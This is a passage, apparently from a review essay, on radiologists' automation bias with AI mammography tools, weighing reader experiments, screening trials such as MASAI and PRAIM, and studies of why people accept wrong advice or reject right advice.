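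*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026) removed that doubt by testing the same readers with and without AI prompts. The ten readers worked in the British National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms under both conditions while a camera tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cases with false negatives and 14 with false positives, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

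Eye tracking suggests that the readers missed cancers partly because they searched less, and not only because they dismissed lesions they had seen on the AI's advice. On these cases, they fixed their gaze on points in the image less often and for less time, according to the radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie). An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), may show the useful side of the same effect. RSNA (2025) reports that the study's 12 screening radiologists detected cancer more accurately and gave more attention to suspicious areas when they used approved AI software. Drawing the eye to a marked area helps when the cancer is there, but it may leave less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

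The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the share of right answers lost when the AI was wrong. This helps compare the two kinds of error.

| Study | What the AI did | Right without AI | Right with AI | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Left a cancer unmarked | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Taib and colleagues | Left a cancer unmarked | 71% | 39% | 45% |
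| Bernstein and colleagues | Labelled a cancer "normal" | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% | 19–31% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Labelled a healthy scan "abnormal" | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% | 60–71% |

False alarms did the most harm by this measure, but the scans involved were also easier to misread. Even without AI, the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study ordered follow-up for about half of the eight healthy scans, so these scans must have looked suspicious. The four cancers were so visible that hardly anyone missed them unaided. A label probably influences a doubtful reading more than a clear one, whether the label is "normal" or "abnormal". The two cancer-detection studies in the table fit this pattern, since their cancers were harder to see and the readers lost about half of their correct detections.

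In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, the AI's suggested grade was too high for four breasts and too low for four others. The radiologists erred in the same direction as the AI in 73% of decisions when the grade was too low, and in 58% when it was too high. The difference might mean that false reassurance is more persuasive than a false alarm, but a single breast could account for most of it, because the radiologists largely ignored one of the only four grades that were too high.

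The experiments show that software can mislead readers as badly by failing to flag an abnormality as by flagging one that isn't there, but they don't establish which kind of error is more common. The risk from missed findings is easy to overlook. Many of the readers in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned its software to catch nearly every aneurysm, and they showed little concern about what it might miss. The study could not test whether their confidence was justified, because it did not select any scans in which the software had missed an aneurysm.

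### What does experience protect against?

Experience seems to protect against false alarms better than against missing marks. The three very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 19 of 30 with its false marks. Dratsch and colleagues also found that more experienced radiologists were less swayed by suggested grades that were too high. Their measure of how far these suggestions pulled a reader's grades averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

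The screening readers Taib and colleagues tested were at least as experienced, but they still lost nearly half of their correct detections when the AI left a cancer unmarked. One possible reason is that expertise helps more with false marks than with missing ones. A false mark draws attention to a particular spot, where a neuroradiologist who has seen thousands of arteries can recognise a harmless loop. When a mark is missing, a radiologist may end her search before she reaches the cancer, so knowing what a small cancer looks like doesn't help her.

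This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies compared beginners and veterans on both kinds of error. One study also had only five very experienced radiologists, and the other had only three. Even against explicit advice, experience only partly protected radiologists. When the suggested BI-RADS grade was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still chose a wrong grade more than half the time.

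In the largest study, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, errors among the 92 radiologists did not differ significantly with experience of mammography or of AI. But the study measured experience by how often and how recently participants had read mammograms, and more than half read fewer than ten a week. Few were comparable to a full-time breast specialist.

Radiography students said the AI's reading changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. Wrong readings lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3, but these figures are rough because each person gave so few answers.

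Beginners also have better reasons to defer. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were less confident in their own grades than the others. If their lower confidence was justified, following the AI more often was partly sensible. The trainees who accepted false aneurysms were also the only group whose detection of real ones improved significantly with the software.

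### From the test set to the clinic

Reader experiments differ from clinical work in ways that could make overreliance look either worse or better than it is. Sánchez reasonably concludes that the mammography experiments by Dratsch and Taib show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong AI output, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

Dratsch, Bernstein, Rezazade Mehrizi and their colleagues invented the AI advice in their experiments. This let them control which cases got wrong advice, but invented errors may not resemble real ones. Bernstein and colleagues, for example, labelled as "normal" lung cancers that almost every radiologist can see, which a good program would seldom miss. Real programs may fail more often on subtle cancers. Radiologists also miss these unaided, so wrong advice would have fewer correct readings to change. However, the aneurysm study used real software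 errors, and they still misled its trainees.

*The AI was wrong too often.* It was wrong on 13% of the X-rays in Bernstein and colleagues' study, 27% of the breasts in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' and 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues'. Such rates inflate the total number of mistakes. But they may also make radiologists warier of each suggestion, as the falling trust scores in Rainey and colleagues' study suggest.

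Studies without planted errors suggest that AI changes readings less often in ordinary cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) gave ten radiology residents 112 consecutive examinations from one Romanian centre. The residents graded each breast unaided, then reconsidered their grades four weeks later with commercial AI. They changed only 9.7% of 2,230 grades. Among breasts that two experts judged suspicious, the share the residents graded 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. But the 9.7% is a share of all readings, including the many in which the AI gave no reason for a change, so it can't be compared with an error rate on wrong advice. The residents could also see their first grades, which may have discouraged changes, and no group reconsidered its grades without AI.

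*Too many patients were ill.* This may be the most important difference, because it changes how likely a flag or an all-clear is to be correct. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, half of the patients had cancer and 41 of the 49 "abnormal" labels were correct, so radiologists were usually right to follow one. In the screening example from the previous section, only about 1 flag in 19 was correct. Kim and colleagues estimate that in a group where 2% of people have an aneurysm, about one in nine AI findings would be real. Clinicians who see that many false alarms may learn to dismiss flags, so the experiments could exaggerate this kind of commission error.

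All-clears, by contrast, were more reliable in the screening example, where about 1,499 in 1,500 were correct, than in the experiment, where 37 of 41 were (about 90%). Radiologists have far more reason to trust an all-clear in the clinic than in the laboratory, so the experiments could understate how readily they would accept a wrong one.

No patients were at stake in these experiments, so radiologists may have taken less care than usual, or more because they were being watched. Kim and colleagues think their readers were probably more thorough than usual, because they were told to look for aneurysms and had no clinical workload to get through. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or administration, when they were less tired than on a normal shift. They also had no lateral views or patient histories, either of which might have helped them catch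 the AI's errors.

A study can also miss the effect of wrong AI advice if it records only how readers grade the images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents read breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. The accuracy of their BI-RADS grades did not fall significantly, but in 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the wrong estimate.

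Radiologists do not always defer more to an AI than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers' decisions when the first opinion came from an AI and when it came from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers' odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person), because the AI's specificity was lower at the threshold the researchers had set.

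Wrong AI readings may strongly affect radiologists' decisions on those cases but have only a small effect across a whole screening programme. In the screening example, the AI cleared 6 of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women. If radiologists behaved as they did in Taib and colleagues' study, they would find about four of those six without AI and about two with it, so the AI would cause about two more missed cancers. It would also flag the other 54. If those flags helped radiologists find three cancers they would otherwise have missed, the programme would find more cancers with AI than without it, but it would still miss about two that a radiologist working alone would have found.

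## Does overreliance cost patients in real screening programmes?

The older CAD programs probably harmed some patients, mostly through false alarms. In field studies, screening with modern AI has found more cancers with no sign of net harm, but the studies' designs can't show how many patients were harmed by overreliance.

### CAD in routine practice

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, during which seven installed CAD. At those seven, sensitivity rose from 80.4% before CAD to 84.0% after, which could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after. Together, these figures mean roughly 600 more healthy women were called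 back for each additional cancer found. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, point out that detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 (p = 0.09), without a similar rise in invasive cancers.

A year after Fenton's study, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues acknowledged the dispute in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008) but still expected CAD to become increasingly important. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) then compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD between 2003 and 2009. Among 323,973 women, sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. A later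 paper on training radiologists, *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, cites these figures when describing the controversy over CAD.

More worryingly, Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without had about half the odds of detecting a cancer when they used CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Omission errors would produce this pattern, but the mammograms were not randomly assigned and the confidence interval is wide.

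CAD had looked better in tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers had gone undetected at screening. CAD raised the share of cancers they identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they would have recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. This meant about two more false alarms for each additional cancer identified in the test. If the same changes occurred among 1,000 screened women, six of whom had cancer, radiologists would find about 0.6 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women, which is more than a hundred additional false alarms per additional cancer.

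The program had also marked something on 82% of the cancer-free cases. A radiologist using CAD in a clinic would therefore mostly be dismissing marks on healthy tissue, and could easily dismiss the rare mark on a cancer too.

### What an interval cancer can reveal

If a radiologist and an AI both clear a scan, nobody does a biopsy, so a missed tumour stays hidden until it causes symptoms or another examination finds it. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers are the closest available sign of tumours that the AI and the radiologist both missed. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says researchers also use interval cancers as a substitute for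 deaths from breast cancer, which take a long time to evaluate.

The sign is imperfect because many interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar review of 46 cases with three-dimensional mammograms, radiologists classed 17% as missed and another 22% as showing slight but significant signs. They saw nothing in 41%. The shares with visible signs may be too high, since people who know that a cancer developed will find it easier to see.

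### MASAI

MASAI randomly assigned about 105,900 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before turning on the marks that showed suspicious areas.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

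| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is a very good result for a system that removed the second reader from more than nine scans in ten.

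The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it did not establish a decrease.

The improvement in sensitivity (p = 0.031) also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have made the woman ill. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, which suggests that overdiagnosis does not explain most of the gain.

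### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme. The AI software tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had cleared the scan. The alert outlined the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Two radiologists read every scan, and a scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

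After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled slightly fewer women. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their old software for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. Several checks supported their adjustment, but random assignment would have given stronger evidence.

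### How a net benefit can hide overreliance

PRAIM's raw counts show how AI could help many patients while misleading radiologists about a few. In the AI group, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after an alert changed a radiologist's mind. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other reader might have caught some of them.

The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with this tag, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software had also classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than it did. Omission errors could explain the difference.

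This is weak evidence because the counts are small and unadjusted, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. The AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women with normal-tagged scans (1.2%, against 1.1%), which suggests the readers had not stopped looking. Even if overreliance did cause all 16 missed cancers, the benefit of the alerts would have been many times larger than that harm, though the women with those cancers would still have been worse off.

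Neither study can isolate overreliance, because neither recorded how the same radiologist would have read the cleared scans if she had not used the AI. MASAI also changed several things at once. A radiologist who missed a cancer on a scan scored 3 may have trusted the score or made an ordinary mistake that a second reader would have caught.

MASAI had too few interval cancers to detect a modest effect anyway. In the screening example used earlier, AI caused about two additional missed cancers per 10,000 women, which would be about 11 in MASAI's AI group. That group had about 82 interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 65 to 102, so a difference of 11 could not be distinguished from chance.

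Lång and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false positives had not increased. That is reasonable evidence about commission errors, but it would not show whether radiologists missed cancers by looking less carefully at low-scored scans. The trial's designers displayed the scores hoping to make radiologists less suspicious of low-risk scans and more suspicious of high-risk ones.

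### When the AI is right and the reader dismisses it

Data on alerts suggest the opposite problem, underreliance. In the MASAI trial, the software flagged 655 scans as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. In the part of the trial that Lång and colleagues analysed, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this category had cancer. Whether the radiologists were right not to recall the others depends on how many of those women later developed cancer.

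PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 52%. Of the alerts they accepted, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow up the rejected alerts for two to three years, since each rejection could be a sensible decision or a missed opportunity.

The clearest comparison comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI each assessed every scan. If any of them flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it with access to the AI's findings. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column multiplies these two figures.

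| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiologists were three times as likely to recall women flagged by one colleague as women flagged only by the AI, yet they found twice as many cancers per flagged scan in the AI-only group. This suggests that they gave the AI too little weight compared with a colleague, although nobody knows how many cancers were among the 95% of AI-only cases they dismissed.

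Doctors also dismiss correct warnings from other doctors. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a 2022 study of double reading without AI, found that one of the two radiologists had judged the scan negative in nearly a quarter of screen-detected cancers. Women cleared after a consensus discussion had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both radiologists had initially cleared.

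Reviews of interval cancers give a rough idea of how much harm comes from dismissing AI advice. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that about 45% of interval cancers had received the AI's top score at the earlier screening. In a 2024 Norwegian review, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location*, the AI had marked the right place in 78% of such cases. Combining these figures suggests that AI could locate about a third of interval cancers at the earlier screening.

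But the mark was in the right place and the cancer reasonably visible to the reviewing radiologists in only 21% of the top-scored cases. That is about 9% of all interval cancers, close to the 12% reduction in MASAI. The match may be chance, given how uncertain the 12% is, but it would make sense if radiologists act on a mark only when they can see something there themselves. Recalling every woman with a top score would catch more cancers, but it would raise the recall rate from 2.1% to 7.2%.

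A further test may be more useful than a second look at the same image. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on women with clear mammograms whom an AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who also had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

### When the AI is taken away

Overreliance could also harm patients examined without AI, if regular use of AI has weakened their doctors' skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without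 AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors were experienced, so a decline this fast would be alarming. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 734 of them with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. AI generally raises detection in randomised trials, so this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

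Loss of skill could also distort trials of AI in screening. MASAI's 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, the comparison group's results would have been worse and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this, since the comparison group's detection rate was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as the rate Lång and colleagues reported for the programme before the trial.

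### Do the field studies contradict the experiments?

Radiologists appear less likely to accept the AI's false alarms in screening programmes than in experiments. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, they went along with most of the false "abnormal" labels, while radiologists in the screening programmes rejected most of the AI's alerts. The best explanation is that cancer is rare in screening, so radiologists see so many false alarms that they get used to dismissing them. In MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, they could also discuss a doubtful case with a colleague, while the radiologists in the experiments decided alone.

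The CAD results are consistent with this explanation, even though radiologists using CAD called back more healthy women. If CAD marked about 80% of healthy scans, as in the 2003 test, then a 3-point fall in specificity means that radiologists gave in to the marks on only about 4% of the marked healthy scans. They dismissed nearly all the false marks, but there were so many that the rest still led to more callbacks. Modern AI raises far fewer alarms. MASAI's software was set to mark only about 30% of scans.

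The large losses that Taib and colleagues measured concern only the few cancers that an AI misses, so they mostly don't conflict with a programme finding more cancers overall. Readers' experience is unlikely to protect the programmes from these losses, since Taib's readers were about as experienced as MASAI's. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. They may have searched the tagged scans less carefully, but normal scans are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't time readings done without AI.

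Reliance may also change as radiologists get used to a tool. The increase in cancers found in MASAI was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more. If so, they did not become much more willing to act on its strongest warnings, since they recalled 38.6% of the extra-high-risk women in the first part of the trial and about 40% in the rest. Greater trust could have had more effect on how carefully they read the low-scored scans, but recall rates don't measure that.

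## Why do people accept wrong advice, and why do they sometimes reject right advice?

People tend to accept wrong advice when checking it doesn't seem worth the effort or when they doubt their own judgement. When they already have an answer they feel sure of, they tend to reject advice even if it is right. Experiments support these explanations. There is less direct evidence for other plausible explanations, such as that people check less when several readers share responsibility for a scan.

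Ibrahim and colleagues trace reliance on AI to three estimates: how likely the AI is to be right, how likely the user is to be right alone, and how much is at stake. Users make these estimates less carefully when they are short of time or attention. A radiologist might rely too much on the software because she overrates it, underrates herself, or has forty scans left to read.

### Saving effort

Suppose the software has cleared a mammogram, and the radiologist can either accept that result or spend two more minutes comparing the images with last year's. In the earlier screening example, only about 1 in 1,500 all-clears was wrong, so if she checks every one, she will spend the extra two minutes each time and almost never change her report.

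Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from about 2022, modelled this trade-off with a recruiter. An AI gives her a signal about a candidate, from which she works out the probability that the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to her. Studying the application guarantees a right decision but takes effort, which reduces that value by C, where C is less than ½. Following the AI takes no effort. Studying is therefore worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she studies the application of someone with an 80% chance of being good. She accepts someone with a 95% chance without studying the application, and one in 20 such decisions is wrong.

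A more accurate AI produces more of these near-certain cases, so the recruiter in the model checks less. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she checks everything, or with a perfect AI, because it needs no checking. Between these extremes some errors get through, and a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Her choice to check less is still reasonable, because preventing the errors she risks would take more effort than it is worth to her. But the model assumes that anyone who makes the effort always gets the right answer, which Dell'Acqua concedes is unrealistic.

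He then hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants had enough mathematical ability to deserve an interview for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI were told in their instructions how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The table covers the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures for each AI are the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

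| | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 seconds | – | 72.3% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 30.2 seconds | 53.1% | 75.4% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 18.8 seconds | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| Perfect AI | 18.8 seconds | 84.9% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI, and this difference is very unlikely to be chance. But recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The evidence that the less accurate AI made recruiters work harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that the more accurate one made them slack off.

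The claim that better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). When Dell'Acqua combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a ten-point scale, the group with the weaker AI scored 0.2 points higher, which is borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. He points out that the instructions also differed, describing the better AI as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as having performed "well" with "some". He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, in the popular book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with good AI did worse than those with none. In Dell'Acqua's paper, they did slightly better.

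The 53% rate reported for following the 75%-accurate AI is also odd. A recruiter who ignored that AI and was right 72% of the time on her own would still match its recommendations about 61% of the time by chance. Either recruiters deliberately contradicted the AI, or "following" meant something stricter than agreeing with it.

Collins notes that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice. Overriding it lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. So on the yes/no decisions, this well-known experiment on overreliance also shows people rejecting too much good advice.

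Saving effort is one of the better-tested explanations for why people accept wrong advice. People adjusted their effort to what they believed about the AI. The eye-tracking results of Taib and colleagues fit this explanation, since radiologists searched less on scans where the AI had missed a cancer. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking less are also more likely to rely too much on AI.

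### Anchoring on an answer

*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first piece of information you receive. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who notices faint lines radiating from a lesion, a warning sign of cancer. The software has given the lesion a low malignancy score, so she sets her concern aside and reports it as probably benign. A biopsy later finds an invasive tumour. The case is an illustration rather than data, and the same outcome could equally come from saving effort or from self-doubt. To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to give some radiologists the score before they look at the scan and others the same score afterwards.

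People also anchor on their own answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players in nine teams. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, an AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

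When a team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer, the team did not accept it in 3.9% of cases. When a team was right, it switched to an AI's wrong answer in 1.7% of cases. These rates are approximate, because the published denominators (998 and 666) add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study. The 1.7% also makes teams look better at resisting wrong advice than they were, because in about nine-tenths of the cases where a team was right, at least one AI supported its answer.

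Half of the missed opportunities came from 31 cases, which were about 3% of the chances to be helped. In these cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one, and the teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A radiologist who has already decided that a lump is benign may react the same way to a low score from the software, taking it as a second opinion and looking no further.

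Gor and colleagues' evidence on agreement between the two AIs is contradictory. They write that teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one. But their detailed figures show no such errors in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed, and a rate of 12.9% in the 62 cases where the AIs' answers conflicted with the team's. The finding about one AI agreeing with a wrong human answer is more reliable. The car buyers behaved similarly when they took two matching verdicts from one model as confirmation.

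### Learned trust and fading attention

A radiologist who checks the software's first fifty grades and finds them all correct has good reason to trust the next one. But if those fifty scans were easy, the software may still grade difficult ones badly. Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct suggestions to build trust. Every participant saw a correct run first, so we can't tell from the results how much it affected their trust in later suggestions.

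The quiz tournament shows more clearly how people learn. On some questions an AI could answer without consulting its team, at the risk of losing points, and the team could mute it for the rest of the game. The AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. With hindsight, 73% of the mutings came too late and 18% too early. That is a harsh standard, because the ideal timing depended on questions nobody had yet heard, but it suggests that teams often kept trusting an AI after its performance had declined. Teams improved at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. They found out within seconds whether an answer was correct, whereas a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer.

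*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed the clinical use of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists' disagreements with it fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned how good the AI was, or they may have stopped questioning it, but we can't tell which from disagreement rates alone.

Attention can also fade without any change in what a person believes. In another of Conti and colleagues' illustrations, a radiologist glances quickly at a mammogram that the software left unmarked and signs it off. If asked, she might say that the software misses some cancers, but she wasn't looking for one at that moment.

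The aviation experiments described earlier fit this account, since the computer in them seldom failed. The recruiter study is weaker evidence. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 33 seconds on each application in the first half of the main task and 28 in the second, but their accuracy held up, so they may just have become faster with practice. Their AI was also wrong a quarter of the time, so its errors were not rare. Fading vigilance remains a plausible mechanism in radiology, but a convincing test would need long sessions with software that makes errors about as rarely as it does in a clinic.

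### Authority, shared responsibility and workload

Holm and colleagues suggest that a junior doctor may feel that overruling an AI is like overruling a senior colleague who has given advice over the phone, but they offer no data to support this. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested whether the source of advice matters. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all the advice in the experiment, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate, whichever label it had.

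This suggests that advice can mislead people even when they don't see machines as especially authoritative. The recall rates in ScreenTrustCAD suggested that specialists may even trust the software less than they trust their peers. Deference to authority could still explain much of what trainees do, particularly when they are following a hospital guideline to consult the system.

When two radiologists and a program share responsibility for a scan, each radiologist may search a little less carefully because the others will probably catch what she misses. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it here is indirect. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the effect of keeping the AI's label on file suggests that people think about who will be held responsible for an error, which is not quite the same as relying on another reader. Dell'Acqua cites a 2021 videogame experiment he ran with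 Kogut and Perkowski as evidence that people may try less hard with an AI partner than with a human one. But he attributes the reduced effort to mistrust of the AI, not to confidence that it will make up for what they don't do.

A radiologist with ninety scans to read before the end of her shift can't reconsider every one. Holm and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into decision support, list heavy workload, complex tasks and time limits among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. But overload can't be the whole explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites studies in which automation bias appeared even among people with only one task to do, and grew as the advice became harder to verify. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study often took part on days without clinical duties, and wrong labels still misled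 them.

### Doubt and confidence

How sure people are of their own answer strongly predicts which mistake they make. The quiz teams show this clearly.

| | Unsure of first answer | Confident in first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong, rejected right AI answer | 1.1% of 820 cases | 16.9% of 178 cases |
| Team right, switched to wrong AI answer | 8.8% of 34 cases | 1.3% of 632 cases |

The 8.8% is only three cases, so the evidence on underreliance is much stronger than that on overreliance. Still, as one would expect, unsure teams accepted almost anything the AIs offered, while confident teams rejected help they needed.

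When teams had no answer or little confidence in one, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases, so deferring when in doubt was a good policy. It is probably a good policy for many inexperienced radiologists too. Low confidence causes harm when it is misplaced, as when a radiologist correctly spots an irregular edge but then doubts herself and dismisses it.

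Experience can also lead people to reject right advice. Among recruiters with the perfect AI, the less experienced gained 16.8 percentage points in accuracy over similar recruiters without AI, while the more experienced gained only 10.9. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters' habit of thinking for themselves, which helped them when the AI was 75% accurate but limited their gains when it made no mistakes.

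### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

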